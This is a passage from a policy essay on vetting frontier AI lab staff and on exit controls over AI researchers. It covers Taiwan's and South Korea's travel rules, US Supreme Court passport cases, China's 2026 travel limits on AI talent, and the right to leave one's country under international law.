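An equivalent law for AI would solve the consent problem, because it would bind the American, the visa holder and a student who had never worked at a lab. It would also close the gap in the classification rules, because it would apply regardless of who had paid for the research. But few people design nuclear weapons, and almost nobody does so by accident, whereas tens of thousands of people work on making models train more efficiently, often for ordinary products. Any of them could commit an offence by telling a colleague about a good result. The MIRI draft's system for reporting accidental discoveries would help only if researchers could tell that they had made one.

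### Vetting the staff of frontier labs

As of December 2026, American law does not require clearances for frontier AI research in general, but support for vetting researchers is growing. RAND, a research organisation, warns that losing algorithmic insights could save a rival years of work. Nevo argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that the labs' published plans are too weak, and that Google DeepMind's would not stop insiders even for models that could help cause mass casualties. Some labs are acting on their own. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that OpenAI and Anthropic have recruited from the intelligence agencies. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that Washington should take responsibility for the labs' security instead of leaving it to the companies.

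A presidential memorandum from June 2026, issued about a week before the order on Anthropic's models, told the Pentagon, the energy department and the intelligence agencies to form security partnerships with companies within 120 days. The partnerships are to include help with vetting staff. Crowell & Moring's *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI* notes that they are voluntary and open to "willing" companies.

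The most detailed proposal, which Khawam and Schnabel published in Just Security in July 2026, would vet employees according to the harm each could do. Most staff would need only a check of their immigration status and of government watch lists. People who query unreleased models, or test whether models can help with weapons or cyberattacks, would also answer questions about regular travel, business ties and other contacts abroad. The few who could copy a model's weights or turn off its safeguards would face something close to a government clearance, with a long questionnaire and continuing checks.

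In California, an employer who commissions an outside background report must tell the candidate what it will cover, get written permission and let the candidate ask for a copy. A counterintelligence specialist told a Senate committee that these rules can stop companies from checking for foreign influence, because they don't want to show the file to a suspected agent. Khawam and Schnabel suggest that the government keep the sensitive material and send the lab only a recommendation. That would protect sources, but the candidate would have no way to correct a mistake, and the lab would have little reason to resist a bad recommendation.

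Vetting like this is designed to protect what a lab has now. It would matter for a later ban mainly because the government would already know who had frontier know-how, and might have had them sign an agreement about future work. Khawam and Schnabel do not propose restricting which jobs people take after they leave.

A full clearance requirement would do more but would exclude a large share of the field. The United States grants clearances only to citizens, with rare and limited exceptions. The visa holder could not get one, and neither could a colleague with a green card, whom the deemed-export rules treat like an American. Nobody outside the labs knows how many people this would affect, because the companies don't publish the nationalities of their staff. The estimate that about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad is an upper bound at best,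 because it includes naturalised citizens and Americans who studied overseas.

Supporters of strict limits think the loss would be worth it. New Kerala (2026), a news site, reported that a group of Republican senators objected in June 2026 to the approval of about 3,200 Chinese nationals to work at American national laboratories in a single year. The senators argued that no vetting could be enough, because Chinese law requires citizens to help the country's intelligence services. Lohn (2026), however, told a congressional commission that American policies that repelled foreign talent had helped China's recruitment drive. On talent flight, Lohn's point seems stronger, because researchers who are dismissed for lack of a clearance take their know-how with them.

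Vetting also misses people. The Soviet spy Klaus Fuchs got into Los Alamos because the British had cleared him and the Americans relied on that clearance. A joint project would probably face the same problem, since it would have to rely on each member state to vet its own citizens. The United States would have to decide whether to trust Britain's vetting of the researcher from London and China's vetting of the one from Hangzhou.

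Slow clearance would be another problem. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) found that existing hiring and clearance procedures cannot bring outside AI experts into government quickly enough for a crisis. If a joint project opened in a hurry, thousands of researchers might apply on the day their firms had to stop frontier development, then wait months for an answer. Meanwhile, they would have no frontier work and no secrecy agreement, and foreign labs could make them offers.

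## How states stop people from leaving

While researchers wait for a clearance, a government could use exit controls to keep them from accepting foreign job offers. An exit control is any state measure that prevents a person from leaving the country or requires permission to leave. Officials can use one without proving that anyone has broken a contract or passed on a secret.

### From a travel form to a ban at the border

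The mildest measure is to require people to report their trips, as American clearance holders already must. Anyone who files the form can still go, but the government knows where they are. A prior-approval rule makes travellers ask first and lets officials refuse. Some employers hold their staff's passports, as DeepSeek has reportedly done. A state can also refuse or cancel a passport, or order border officers to turn back a named person.

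| Measure | Who decides | Are there reasons? | Is there an appeal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of travel | The traveller | None needed | None needed |
| Prior approval | A ministry or committee | Depends on the country | Usually through ordinary administrative appeals |
| Passport held by an employer | The employer, sometimes at the state's request | Often none | Often only a complaint or a lawsuit |
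| Passport refused or cancelled (US citizens) | The State Department | Yes, in writing | A hearing inside the department, then the courts |
| Ban at the border (non-citizens in the US) | Immigration officials | Yes, as far as security allows | A hearing, but officials may use secret evidence |

Democracies use several of these measures, mostly against people who owe money or face criminal charges. Under the American passport rules in the eCFR, the State Department must refuse a passport to parents who owe more than a set amount of child support and to people with seriously overdue tax debts, and it may refuse one to anyone wanted for a felony. South Korea's justice minister can stop a crime suspect from leaving, usually for a month at a time.

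A British researcher is in a weaker position than an American one, because the home secretary can withdraw a British passport without relying on a statute. The home secretary must believe that the holder's plans are so undesirable that letting them keep the passport would be against the public interest. Ministers have used this power mainly against people they suspected of terrorism. The holder can ask a court to review the decision but has no ordinary right of appeal.

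### Taiwan's permission to visit the mainland

Taiwan requires some technology researchers to get approval before they travel to mainland China. DIGITIMES traces the rule to the case of Hestia Power, a chip-design company part-owned by a state-backed research institute. The company unexpectedly disbanded in February 2021, and key staff and technology moved to a Shanghai firm with nearly the same name.

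Taiwan's legislature passed the rule in May 2022. Lee and Li's *Amendments to the National Security Act and the Act Governing Relations* explains that it covers people who work on "national core critical technologies" with government money, both during that work and for three years after they leave it. The government named 22 such technologies in December 2023 and later added more. The rules for identifying covered projects apply only when the government provides more than half of a project's funding. The funding agency gives the immigration agency the names of the project's leader and of staff with access to its technical secrets, and notifies those people.

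Anyone on the list has to apply at least seven working days before travelling and attach an itinerary and any invitation. According to an official guide, acceptable reasons include visiting close relatives who live on the mainland, seeing a sick family member and attending work-related exchanges. Travellers also need approval to change planes on the mainland, even if they never leave the airport. There is a faster procedure for emergencies.

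The funding agency ticks "agree" or "disagree" on the application form, which asks for an explanation only if the agency has something particular to add. A committee with members from the interior ministry, the National Security Bureau, the justice ministry and other bodies then decides, and applicants learn the result by email. A refused applicant can presumably appeal, as with any other administrative decision. Travellers have to report to the funding agency when they return.

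Travelling without approval carries a fine of NT$2 million to NT$10 million, or about US$72,000 to US$358,000 at the exchange rate Taipei Times (2021) used. The trip itself carries no prison term, but stealing the technology carries up to 12 years. The fine would worry most academics more than it would a frontier AI researcher. Xuechen Li, the engineer xAI sued, had sold shares worth about twenty times the maximum fine.

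Taiwan does not appear to publish how many people apply, how many it refuses or how many it has fined, so outsiders cannot tell whether the rule keeps people at home. The rule also has large gaps. An engineer whose project is privately funded can go to Shanghai without applying for permission, and a listed researcher can meet a mainland recruiter in Tokyo. Before the rule passed, the Economic Democracy Union, a Taiwanese campaign group, argued that it should cover more people. A similar rule for AI would miss nearly everyone at the leading American labs unless the legislature dropped the funding test.

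Taiwan has a stricter rule for people who handle state secrets, who need permission to leave for any destination.

### South Korea's register of specialists

South Korea relies more on knowing where its specialists go. One law protects "national core technologies", whose loss could badly damage national security or the economy. A second, in force since August 2022 according to Chambers' *Korea Implements New Act on Special Measures for Strengthening and Protecting Competitiveness*, adds "strategic technologies", which matter for supply chains, exports and jobs.

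Article 14 of the second law lets the South Korean government look up when key researchers leave the country, as KED Global's *S. Korea to track engineers' travel to control tech leaks* reported before the law took effect. Companies can also ask these researchers to sign contracts that limit moves to foreign competitors. In late 2021, the government announced that it would build its own database of core personnel to prevent them from moving abroad, according to Kwon's *'Core Technology' Companies Face Tougher Overseas Sales*.

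Leaking a strategic technology abroad carries at least five years in prison, but a specialist commits no crime by flying abroad. The travel records mainly help investigators, who might notice that an engineer flies to the same Chinese city every weekend. Critics objected that using the records this way invades researchers' privacy, and people in the industry told KED Global that the government should watch the foreign companies doing the poaching. An official said at the time that the government had not yet asked companies for the relevant information. The government does not appear to have published figures on its use of the power since then.

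### Three passport cases

The U.S. Code's *Aliens and Nationality* requires American citizens to have a valid passport to leave the country, a rule that before 1978 applied only in wartime or a declared emergency. The State Department can therefore stop most citizens from leaving by refusing them a passport, and the Supreme Court has ruled three times on when it may do so.

The first case involved Rockwell Kent, an artist who wanted to visit England and attend a peace conference in Helsinki. The State Department considered him a Communist and would not process his passport application until he stated under oath whether he had ever belonged to the party. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for him, five to four, in *Kent v. Dulles* (1958). It held that leaving the country is part of the "liberty" the Constitution protects, that only Congress can authorise limits on it, and that courts should read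 any such authority narrowly. It found that Congress had approved passport refusals over doubtful allegiance or unlawful conduct, but not over political beliefs. The majority said wartime might be different.

On the same day, the Court ruled for Weldon Dayton, a physicist who wanted to do experimental research in India. The department had cited his links to Communists and to people it suspected of belonging to a Soviet spy ring. Like Kent, he won because the department had relied on his associations. It had not argued that his knowledge of physics was dangerous, so the case left open whether such knowledge could justify refusing a passport.

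By then Congress had made it a crime for members of registered Communist organisations to apply for a passport. The Court struck down the law in *Aptheker v. Secretary of State* (1964) because it treated every member alike, whatever the person knew, believed or planned to do abroad. A member would have broken this law by applying for a passport to visit a relative in Ireland or read manuscripts in Oxford, but not by going to Canada to plot against the United States, since Americans could then travel there without a passport. The Court also held that Congress could have protected national security by less drastic means.

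The government won the third case. Philip Agee, a former CIA officer living in West Germany, had announced a campaign to expose the agency's officers around the world. The secretary of state revoked his passport in 1979 under a rule that covers activities abroad likely to cause "serious damage" to national security or foreign policy. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the revocation by seven votes to two in *Haig v. Agee* (1981). The majority distinguished Agee's conduct from Kent's beliefs, and held that the freedom to travel abroad is weaker than the right to travel between American states. It also held that the department did not have to give Agee a hearing before revoking his passport, because a statement of reasons and the offer of a prompt hearing afterwards were enough.

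### The power to hold non-citizens

The government has much broader power over non-citizens, who may leave only under rules the president sets. Under those rules, set out in eCFR's *Control of Aliens Departing from the United States*, officers must stop any non-citizen whose "technical or scientific training and knowledge" an enemy or potential enemy might use to defeat American or allied military operations. This includes green card holders, even though they are exempt from the deemed-export rules.

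The officer serves a written order, which becomes final after 15 days unless the person asks for a hearing. At the hearing, the person can bring a lawyer, call witnesses and see the evidence. However, officials may withhold evidence they consider too sensitive to disclose and still base their decision on it. The person cannot appeal further within the government. The procedure for citizens who lose a passport is fairer in its use of evidence, because the hearing officer may consider only information that the citizen has also received.

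The United States used an earlier version of this power on Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist at Caltech who had helped found its Jet Propulsion Laboratory. He lost his security clearance in 1950 over alleged Communist ties and decided to return to China. Immigration officials forbade him to leave, and he spent the next five years under restrictions in Los Angeles. The government let him go in 1955, during talks about Americans held in China, and he later led China's missile program.

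Five years away from secret work must have made some of Qian's knowledge obsolete. But China had almost no missile program in 1955, so even dated expertise was valuable there. The US government delayed his return but also gave him strong reason to work for China.

The Chinese visa holder in San Francisco could face a similar order not to leave the United States if officials still regarded China as a potential enemy. That would be harsh and absurd, because immigration law would require the same person to leave if no other employer offered sponsorship. Officials would find such an order harder to justify if China had joined the agreement. The rules also do not clearly cover a researcher who plans to join a civilian lab in a friendly country.

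### Whether AI know-how alone is enough

Under current law, the government almost certainly could not stop a US citizen from leaving the country because of AI know-how alone. The rule it used against Agee is still in force, but it applies to a person's activities abroad, and knowing how to train a model is not an activity. If the American from the San Francisco lab applied for a passport to visit her sister in Lisbon, officials would have no good grounds to refuse.

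The State Department would have a better case against a researcher who had signed a contract with a foreign frontier lab. It could argue that her work there was likely to cause serious damage, and judges tend to defer to such assessments. But Agee had conceded for the purposes of his lawsuit that he was causing serious damage, whereas she would dispute it. At her hearing the department would have to show her the evidence it had relied on, which might include intelligence about the lab. The department also could not simply make American passports invalid for the country where the lab is. Since 1978 it has needed specific legal authority to do that unless the country is at war with the United States, has fighting under way or is dangerous for travellers.

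If a do-not-assist statute made it a crime to work for a foreign lab, prosecutors with evidence that a researcher was already conspiring to help one could seek a warrant, and a felony warrant is an ordinary reason to refuse a passport. The government would be punishing her for an agreed plan, though, and would still need proof of that plan.

Congress could instead ban foreign travel by all former frontier researchers. Such a law would have much the same defect as the law in *Aptheker*, since it would treat a holiday and a job at a rival lab alike. The government could reply that the Communists in that case were exercising a right to associate, while a researcher's know-how makes the trip itself dangerous. This distinction is fair but probably would not save a blanket ban when Congress could forbid the work itself. A law that required evidence about each person's plans, set a time limit and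 provided a quick hearing would have a much better chance of surviving a challenge in court.

### People abroad and people in a hurry

Exit controls do not affect researchers who are already abroad, and the leading American labs have offices in several countries. Cancelling the passport of someone abroad makes travel harder but does not bring the person home. Agee was in Germany when the United States revoked his passport, and Grenada and then Nicaragua gave him new ones. A state that wanted AI researchers could give them passports too.

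An exit control can also cause departures before it begins. Someone who is free to leave at any time can stay and see how things turn out, but an announced deadline takes away that option. Suppose staying is worth *S* more to a researcher than moving now, and being unable to leave later would cost *L* if life at home became much worse. If *p* is the chance of that happening, the researcher does better to leave before the deadline when

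p × L > S

If *S* is $200,000 and *L* is $1 million, a risk of just over 20 percent is enough to make a person leave. Without the rule, the same person would have stayed, perhaps permanently. Researchers with the best foreign offers give up the least by moving, so they would tend to leave first.

East Germany gives some evidence that people hurry to leave when they expect a restriction. About 19,000 people left in June 1961 and about 30,000 in July, as rumours spread that the government would close the border in Berlin, which it did on 13 August. Many were also escaping shortages and the forced merger of farms, so the rumours don't explain the whole increase. Taiwan's approval rule took effect on 28 April 2023, about two years after it was first proposed in early 2021. That gave people plenty of time to take a job in Shanghai, though nobody seems to have studied how many did.

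A government can avoid a rush to leave by giving no warning, as the United States nearly did when it gave Americans in Chinese chipmaking five days' notice. But under *Kent*, Congress must authorise limits on citizens' travel, and it rarely passes a law in secret. An international agreement would probably also take months of public negotiation. Legislators could create a standby power long before they needed it, so that officials could act overnight. Foreign researchers might then hesitate to come, and those visiting family abroad might not return.

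### Helping from a distance

Researchers can also pass know-how abroad without leaving the country, and airport checks would not prevent this. For example, a researcher barred from boarding a plane can still send a foreign lab the best ratio of data to model size in an encrypted message.

The usual reply, that building a frontier model takes more than a few messages, is weaker than the same argument about lasers. Collins's laser builders needed contact with people who had a working laser, and a lab abroad would want someone to watch its training runs for months, notice early signs of trouble and teach its staff. But AI researchers already work through a screen on chips in distant data centres, so an adviser in San Francisco could see almost everything that a colleague in the foreign lab saw.

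Still, working remotely for a foreign lab for a year means thousands of hours of calls and connections, any of which an investigator might find. The lab would also have to give an outsider access to its systems from a country whose police could seize the outsider's laptop. If the help were a crime, the researcher would be committing it within reach of arrest. This is probably the most useful thing an exit control adds to a do-not-assist rule, though it would be much less useful against a researcher who helped in a single call.

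## China's travel limits on its AI researchers

China already applies exit controls to people who build frontier models. In early 2025 its officials advised leading AI researchers to avoid visiting the United States. By September 2026 they were requiring some researchers, and some of their relatives, to get permission for any trip abroad. A regulation that took effect that month also lets ministries stop citizens who have broken technology-export rules from leaving the country. The regulation is public, but almost everything known about the permission system comes from anonymous sources who spoke to a handful of Western news organisations.

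### From advice to permission

The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 February 2025 that Chinese officials were discouraging executives in AI, robotics and other sensitive industries from visiting the United States or its allies unless they had to. According to Reuters' summary of the report, *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns* (Timsina, 2025), those who went were told to report their plans beforehand and to brief officials afterwards on what they had done and whom they had met. The advice was not an official ban, according to GZERO Media (2025). The warnings came from officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang, the province that includes Hangzhou.

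Three weeks later The Information, an American technology news site, reported that DeepSeek employees had handed in their passports. Outlets that covered its report disagree about who took them. According to NDTV, the hedge fund High-Flyer, DeepSeek's parent company, was holding the passports of key staff, mainly in research and development, to stop them from leaving without approval. The Asia Business Daily's *Confiscation of Employees' Passports, Ban on Overseas Travel* attributes the confiscation to the Chinese government in one sentence and to High-Flyer in another. The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* reports that it is unclear whether the company or the authorities gave the order, and how many of DeepSeek's roughly 130 employees it affected.

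Some later articles misdate this episode. TNW's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*, from May 2026, dates it to March 2026, but other outlets were repeating The Information's report by 22 March 2025. Beijing therefore took more than a year to extend the curbs from one company to much of the industry, not the two months that TNW's dates imply.

On 26 May 2026, Bloomberg reported wider controls under which government agencies require people doing advanced AI work at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before travelling abroad (*China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms*, Bloomberg Law, 2026). Information Age reports that officials put people on the list for the importance of their work, not only for their seniority. Reuters could not immediately verify Bloomberg's story (Ghosh, *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top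 AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek*, 2026). TNW reports that researchers surrender their passports to their employers, on the grounds that they might know state or commercial secrets.

China has long held the passports of some academics, public employees and executives of state-owned companies. Nusca (2026), in *China restricts travel for top AI talent*, points out that the restrictions were new in focusing on AI and in extending to private companies.

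On 28 September Bloomberg reported that the latest extension of the limits required the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives to get permission even for short trips. Huang (2026), on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, stresses that this was not a blanket ban and that it was unclear whether the rule applied to every restricted person's family. According to InternetUA, two of Bloomberg's sources said officials had already told several specialists about the change, and Beijing planned to add more people to the list over time.

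Wu (2026), also on Newtalk, writes that China's older limits on nuclear scientists and state-company executives sometimes covered relatives, and that outside observers think the new rule is meant to stop whole families from fleeing. That seems likely, because if officials can keep a researcher's spouse and children in China, they can approve a trip to a conference abroad and be fairly confident that the researcher will come back.

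### What the September regulation covers

Premier Li Qiang signed the regulation, State Council Order 841, on 22 July 2026. The government published it on 31 July and it took effect on 15 September, according to The Star's *China to tighten entry and exit controls from Sept 15* (2026). The regulation has only 19 articles, most of them about matters such as visa fraud and travel agents. Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) prints the Chinese text of the first seven articles with an English translation.

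Article 4 gives officials three grounds for stopping a Chinese citizen from leaving:

- **Border offences.** Immigration authorities can impose a ban of six months to three years on someone who has served administrative detention for crossing the border illegally or obtaining travel documents by fraud.
- **Illegal activity abroad that endangered national security and interests.** A State Council department, or the government of the person's home province, can impose a ban of six months to three years, starting when the person returns to China.
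- **Technology violations.** The commerce ministry and other State Council departments can ban someone who has broken export-control, technology-trade or other rules in a way that may endanger the country's industrial or technological security. The article sets no minimum or maximum term.

The technology ground matters most for AI researchers, and it requires less than the ground for border offences. There must be a violation and a possible danger, but no prior punishment or actual harm is needed. Song and Guan (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, conclude that officials may not ban someone merely because of their occupation or employer. The rules name no industry, and expertise alone does not trigger a ban, although Prior (2026), in *China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms*, describes them as aimed at people in batteries, rare earths and AI whose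 expertise threatens security.

An older law weakens that protection. The exit law, in force since 2013, lets State Council departments stop any citizen whose departure they think may endanger national security, even if the person has broken no rule. The law it replaced, reproduced on Jiangsu University's website, had a similar clause. CISTEC, a Japanese centre that advises companies on export controls, nevertheless sees the new regulation as a clearer legal basis for exit bans on security grounds.

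A conversation might also count as a violation. Song and Guan advise companies to ask whether controlled technology could cross the border through spoken communication, remote access or a portable device, and to take particular care when a core team relocates or an employee joins a foreign competitor. A Hangzhou researcher who described a controlled training method in a video interview with a foreign lab might therefore give the ministry grounds for a ban before accepting the job.

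Companies also face restrictions on sending technical staff abroad, arranging foreign training and giving technical guidance across borders where these involve prohibited exports. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* describes these restrictions as part of outbound-investment rules in force since 1 July 2026. They are close to a do-not-assist rule, though China wrote them to protect its own technology.

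Under Article 6 of the regulation, the department that imposes a ban must tell the person in writing the facts, reasons and legal basis for it, and the available "avenues of redress". The article does not list those avenues, but under China's general administrative law, people can usually ask a ministry to reconsider its decision or sue it.

However, officials do not have to tell the person anything if doing so could affect national security or a criminal investigation. Border officers pass on only what the deciding department has told them to. A researcher could therefore learn of a ban at the airport, without being given reasons, and would find it hard to contest. The government could probably invoke this exception in most frontier AI cases, since it already treats the work as a security matter.

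The Cyberspace Administration of China, which polices online discussion, tried to reassure travellers the week before the rules took effect. It said the measures target people involved in illegal cross-border activities and would not affect citizens with legitimate reasons to travel, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). That is probably true for tourists. In AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, says that the offences "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted", and that outsiders will learn how China uses the power only from actual cases.

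### Permission without a published rule

The approval system for AI staff does not depend on the regulation. Bloomberg reported the system nearly four months before the regulation took effect, and the two work in opposite ways.

| | Exit ban under the regulation | Approval system for AI staff |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Free to leave unless banned | Not free to leave until approved |
| Who it covers | Citizens who have broken certain rules | People whose work officials consider strategically important |
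| Family | Not covered | Some spouses and children |
| Written reasons | Required, with a security exception | None known |
| Review | Redress that the notice must identify | None known |

Song and Guan write that when public officials travel without their employer's approval, or fail to hand back a passport the employer normally keeps, it is generally an internal disciplinary matter. Border officers can enforce an exit restriction only if a competent authority has formally imposed it and notified them. The same presumably holds for an engineer at Alibaba, who could in principle keep a passport, ignore the approval rule and board a plane. But the engineer would risk losing the job, and could not rule out that a ministry had issued a formal ban without announcing it.

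This uncertainty helps the government because a researcher who is refused a trip has no formal decision to challenge in court, which is why TNW calls the passport requirement an exit ban without judicial review. The regulation may also make the informal system easier to enforce. Article 3 requires travellers to give true reasons for their trips, lets immigration officers demand documents and electronic data, and allows them to refuse exit to anyone who lies. A researcher who claimed to be going on holiday but had arranged to meet a recruiter in Tokyo could be refused exit for lying.

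It is unclear whether researchers in China must still ask permission to travel after they resign. Taiwan's similar requirement lasts for three years after the work ends. If China's depends on the employer holding the passport, it would be weakest for the researchers an AI agreement would displace, because an excluded firm that dismissed them would have to return their passports or find a reason to keep them.

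### The founders of Manus

The best-documented exit ban on AI founders came before the regulation. Two Chinese nationals founded Manus in Beijing to build an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks for a user. They later moved its headquarters to Singapore, partly to avoid American limits on investment in Chinese AI and partly to reach foreign customers, according to Prior. In December 2025, Meta agreed to buy the company for $2 billion.

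In March 2026 China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, summoned Manus's founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, who were both living in Singapore, to a meeting in Beijing. Officials questioned them about possible violations of foreign-investment rules and then told them they could not leave China. This account comes from three people who spoke to the Financial Times, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). In April the government ordered Meta to unwind its purchase of Manus. Prior, writing in late September, did not report that the travel ban had ended.

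The two founders had already emigrated with their company, and China could impose an exit ban on them only because they went back for the meeting. They presumably had strong reasons to go, such as relatives in China or the hope of saving the sale. Founders summoned in the future will know what happened to them and may prefer to answer questions by video.

Manus is also an imperfect example of frontier know-how leaving a country, because its agent relied heavily on other companies' models. The government's intervention mainly stopped the sale of a successful company to an American rival. It could do so by pressing Meta and Manus's owners, but it would have had much less leverage over two engineers who resigned and took jobs at Meta's Singapore office.

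### Beijing's reasons and its critics

The government explained the regulation in an official question-and-answer document carried by the financial news service Zhitongcaijing (2026). It said some citizens had illegally transferred technology after leaving the country, and criminals had lured others abroad to work in gambling or telephone fraud. Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026) also lists protecting travellers' lawful rights as an aim.

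The reasons for the approval system are known only second-hand. The Wall Street Journal's sources said officials feared that AI experts would reveal confidential information about China's progress, and that the United States would have executives detained to use as bargaining chips. The officials believed it had done this with the Huawei executive Meng Wanzhou, whom Canada arrested in 2018 at American request. The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission* lists poaching as another concern. That worry is reasonable, since American companies have offered some researchers tens or hundreds of millions of dollars.

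Fear of detention explains the 2025 advice quite well, since the advice covered only travel to the United States and its allies, but it does not explain why a researcher's children would need permission for a short trip. Worries about leaks and poaching better explain the later controls, and similar worries would lead governments to restrict researchers under an AI agreement.

Some critics think the policy will fail to achieve its own aims, whether or not it is lawful under human-rights law. Damien Ma, who directs the research centre Carnegie China, told a Singapore newspaper that for keeping talent, "carrots are more important than sticks", as Nusca reports. Alicia Garcia-Herrero, chief Asia-Pacific economist at the French bank Natixis, quoted by Prior, argued that limits on skilled workers will do more damage than limits on capital. A company cannot easily replace an engineer who cannot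 board a plane, or one who turns down a foreign posting for fear of an indefinite ban. Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore whom Prior also quotes, warned that the controls could erode confidence and speed up the outflow of money they are partly meant to stop. These are informed predictions, but they all date from 2026, too soon for much evidence either way.

In the Australian Institute article, the Oxford doctoral student Alexander Yen opposes copying China's controls but concedes that they may help China keep key people. He suggests that where the public has paid to train strategic talent, democracies could reasonably ask for cooling-off periods, repayment or reports on later jobs.

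### Has anyone stayed who would have left?

There is some evidence that the early advice changed individual trips. Timsina reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, declined an invitation to an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, and that the founder of another large Chinese AI start-up cancelled a trip to the United States in 2024 on instructions from Beijing. The cancelled trip is the better evidence, since Liang may have had other reasons to decline. Neither case involved someone trying to emigrate, and the founder of a large company in China has far more to lose by defying officials than its engineers do.

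Migration figures are hard to interpret. TNW, citing Stanford's AI Index, reports that the number of AI specialists moving to the United States has fallen 89 percent since 2017. Most of that period came before China's controls, and the figure is not limited to people from China. American visa policy, suspicion of Chinese scientists and better jobs at home could all have contributed. DeepSeek built its models mostly with people who had never studied or worked abroad, and they may have had little wish to leave.

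According to InternetUA, Bloomberg expects the policy to make ambitious specialists choose early in their careers between staying in China and leaving. In the earlier example of a researcher facing a deadline, a risk of just over 20 percent was enough to make leaving worthwhile. Being trapped is worse if the controls also cover the researcher's spouse and children. If that raises the cost of being trapped from $1 million to $1.5 million, a risk of just over 13 percent is enough. Beijing's plan to lengthen the list also raises the perceived risk, especially for researchers good enough to expect to be added soon.

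It is unclear whether young researchers are leaving because of the travel limits. Manus moved to Singapore early, but its founders went for customers and capital, before they were banned from travelling. Since the government blocked the sale of Manus, some start-ups have considered moving in the other direction. TNW reports that Moonshot AI and several others may move their legal headquarters back to mainland China, partly because companies registered abroad expect more trouble listing their shares at home. These legal moves are weak evidence of where the companies' engineers want to live.

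The controls may have a larger effect on Chinese researchers who are already abroad. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that China had done a "very good job" of attracting its talent back, but that "it now seems these might be one way journeys". If the Chinese visa holder in San Francisco lost a frontier job, they would have to consider this risk before accepting an offer in Hangzhou. If China had stayed out of an AI agreement, its exit controls might discourage the visa holder from taking know-how to China, which the member states would welcome. If China had joined, the fear of being unable to leave might push the visa holder towards a non-member state.

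Nobody can observe the departures that a control prevents. Suppose Beijing lists 1,000 researchers and ten of them still move abroad in the following year. The policy kept five people in China if 15 would have moved without it, and 90 if 100 would have moved, but the observed number of departures is ten in both cases. If 20 younger researchers also left early to avoid being listed, China would have 15 fewer researchers than it would without the policy in the first case, and 70 more in the second.

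Outsiders could reduce the uncertainty a little by tracking researchers who publish Chinese AI papers, as Marx and colleagues did with Michigan's inventors. They could compare how often these researchers changed country before and after May 2026 with moves in a field the controls do not cover, such as pure mathematics. Because the list is secret, the study would mix restricted people with unrestricted ones, which would make it less precise. Conference attendance would be easier to count, but it measures travel, and a researcher who misses a conference abroad may never have wanted to emigrate.

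Even a good estimate would apply only loosely to a ban on frontier development. Asia Times (2026) describes the regulation as a way to stop experienced engineers from leaking know-how, and exit controls under an AI agreement would have the same purpose. But the people China restricts still have frontier jobs at Alibaba and DeepSeek, with colleagues, computing power and good pay. Those jobs probably keep many of them in the country even without travel limits. Researchers whose firms had to stop frontier development would have lost that reason to stay, so more of them would try to leave, and keeping them in the country would depend more on exit controls.

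## The right to leave one's country and refusals based on secrecy

Exit controls like those in China conflict with a right that most governments have promised to respect. Article 13 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1948, gives everyone the right "to leave any country, including his own", and to return. The Soviet Union, which did not let its citizens travel freely, fiercely opposed the article and abstained from the vote, according to Utrecht University's *Article 13*. The declaration is not a treaty, so it does not bind states by itself. Governments later put the right into treaties, which also set out when a state may limit it.

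### Which states have accepted the right

Under Article 12 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty, everyone "shall be free to leave any country". A state may restrict this freedom only by law, and only where necessary to protect national security, public order, public health or morals, or other people's rights. The restriction must also respect the covenant's other rights, such as freedom from discrimination. Article 2 of Protocol 4 to the European Convention on Human Rights is almost the same, but it also allows restrictions for public safety and crime prevention, and it requires that any restriction be "necessary in a democratic society".

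The covenant had 175 parties in March 2026, according to the Centre for International Law's *1966 International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights*. The Dutch Treaty Database's *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* and *Protocol No. 4 to the Convention for the Protection of Human Rights* show which of the states that matter most for AI have joined each treaty. Only Council of Europe members can join the protocol.

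| State | Covenant | Protocol 4 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Ratified 1992 | Not eligible |
| Britain | Ratified 1976 | Signed 1963, never ratified |
| France and Germany | Ratified | Ratified |
| Switzerland | Joined 1992 | Never joined |
| Russia | Ratified 1973 | Ratified 1998, left the convention in 2022 |
| South Korea | Joined 1990 | Not eligible |
| China | Signed 1998, never ratified | Not eligible |
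| Singapore, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates | Never joined | Not eligible |

*International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights*, a list kept by the UN refugee agency (UNHCR), shows that the three states in the last row are not parties to the covenant. Singapore's absence matters because the MAGIC proposal suggests it as a site for the joint project, whose staff would then live in a country that has not accepted the right to leave. A researcher who took a job in the Gulf would run a similar risk, since the host government might later refuse to let a valuable employee leave.

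Human Rights in China, an advocacy group, explains that China's signature obliges it not to defeat the covenant's purpose but does not bind it to the provisions. The Hangzhou researcher therefore cannot hold China to Article 12. China has ratified the Convention on the Rights of the Child, which protects the right of children and their parents to leave a country when the parents live in different countries. That might help a few of the families who now need permission to travel, though the convention also allows limits for national security.

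Researchers elsewhere would also have trouble using these treaties. The United States ratified the covenant on the understanding that American courts would not apply it directly, so the American in San Francisco would have to rely on the Constitution and the Supreme Court's passport cases. She could not complain to the UN Human Rights Committee, the independent experts who monitor the covenant, because the United States, like Britain and China, has not accepted the procedure for individual complaints.

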